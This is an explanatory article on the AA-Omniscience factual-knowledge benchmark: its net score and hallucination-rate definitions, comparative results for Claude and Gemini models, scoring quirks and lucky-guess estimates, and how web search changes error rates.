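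The current test has 3,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Models get one attempt at each and can't use tools such as web search, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. They write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with no penalty for declining. This is equivalent to taking off one point for each wrong answer, which makes 50% confidence the threshold for answering.

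For the October 2026 update, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, revised ambiguous or mistaken ones, and added new ones. Net scores fell by an average of two points. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67.

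The table below combines that result with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for three other models. The Gemini models ran at their high reasoning setting and the Claude models at their maximum. Some entries are approximate because they were calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rate and net score. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

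| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Truth ratio of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 96% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5, yet it gives fewer wrong answers and a larger share of its answers are true. The rate divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it didn't get right, and Claude Fable 5.2 gets so many right that this denominator is small. Gemini 4 Argon is the best choice for someone who accepts every answer and doesn't mind that it leaves about half of the questions unanswered. People who can check the answers would probably prefer Claude Fable 5.2, which gets far more questions right.

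The rate also depends on the reasoning setting and the version of the test. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium reasoning and 11% at high. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for that model, with 50% accuracy. On the updated questions, Argon's rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. This may be because some of Argon's apparent errors came from faulty questions. A few such questions would make a large difference to the rate of a model that seldom answers wrongly. Small differences between low rates therefore mean little unless the models took the same version of the test.

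The choice of denominator can penalise right answers. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall index, in which accuracy on this test counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. Suppose a model gets 790 out of 1,000 questions right, gets 120 wrong and declines 90, much like Claude Fable 5.2. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, its higher accuracy adds 0.010 points to the index. But its hallucination rate rises from 57.1% (120 of 210) to 57.4% (120 of 209), which subtracts almost 0.014 points, so its overall score falls slightly. For a model with 500 right, 20 wrong and 480 declined, answering another question raises the expected score if the answer is more than about 51% likely to be right.

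### How many right answers were lucky

The number of wrong answers also gives a rough estimate of how many right answers were guesses. Suppose a model's guesses are right with probability q and its other answers are always right. There will then be about q ÷ (1 − q) lucky guesses for every wrong answer. If one guess in ten is right, Claude Opus 5.5, which answered 17% of the questions wrongly, would have made lucky guesses on about 2% of them, or 3% of its right answers. For Gemini 4 Argon, the share would be about 0.5%.

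These estimates depend heavily on q, which nobody has measured. If half of the guesses succeeded, as they would on true-or-false questions, about a quarter of Claude Opus 5.5's right answers would be lucky. Right answers are better evidence of knowledge when a model has to write them itself than when it picks them from a list, because a blind guess at a written answer seldom succeeds. The estimates also assume that all the wrong answers were guesses. A model that has learned a false date from a web page isn't guessing when it repeats the date, so that error can't be used to estimate how many of its right answers were lucky.

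### Differences between subjects

In Jackson and colleagues' original results, models from three different companies each led in at least one of the six domains, so the best model for legal facts may not be the best one for medical facts.

Artificial Analysis currently publishes its results for each domain on a scale from the worst model to the best. Readers can see which model is strongest in law, but not whether models in general are less reliable about law than about health. That comparison would require the numbers of right and wrong answers in each domain.

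### What happens when models can search

Because models can't search during AA-Omniscience, its rates overstate how often a chatbot with web access would be wrong about the same facts. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right without search, and in March 2025 OpenAI reported 90% for a version that could search the web. SimpleQA suits search well because its writers chose questions with short answers they could confirm online.

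Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, also draw on web pages. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes a study in which the company Oumi checked the answers to 4,326 searches, the same as the number of questions in SimpleQA. The answers were accurate 85% of the time in October, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after it switched to Gemini 3. At 91%, almost 400 answers were still wrong. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Deep View that the scale was more worrying than the accuracy rate because so many people use Google.

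These accuracy figures aren't comparable with a hallucination rate of 4% or 50%. If an AI Overview appeared for every search, 9% of the answers were wrong, but the system's hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it would be close to 100%, because it would almost never have declined to answer when it lacked the right answer.

Search reduces errors caused by missing facts, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that their argument about scoring applies equally to models that search. When a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing.
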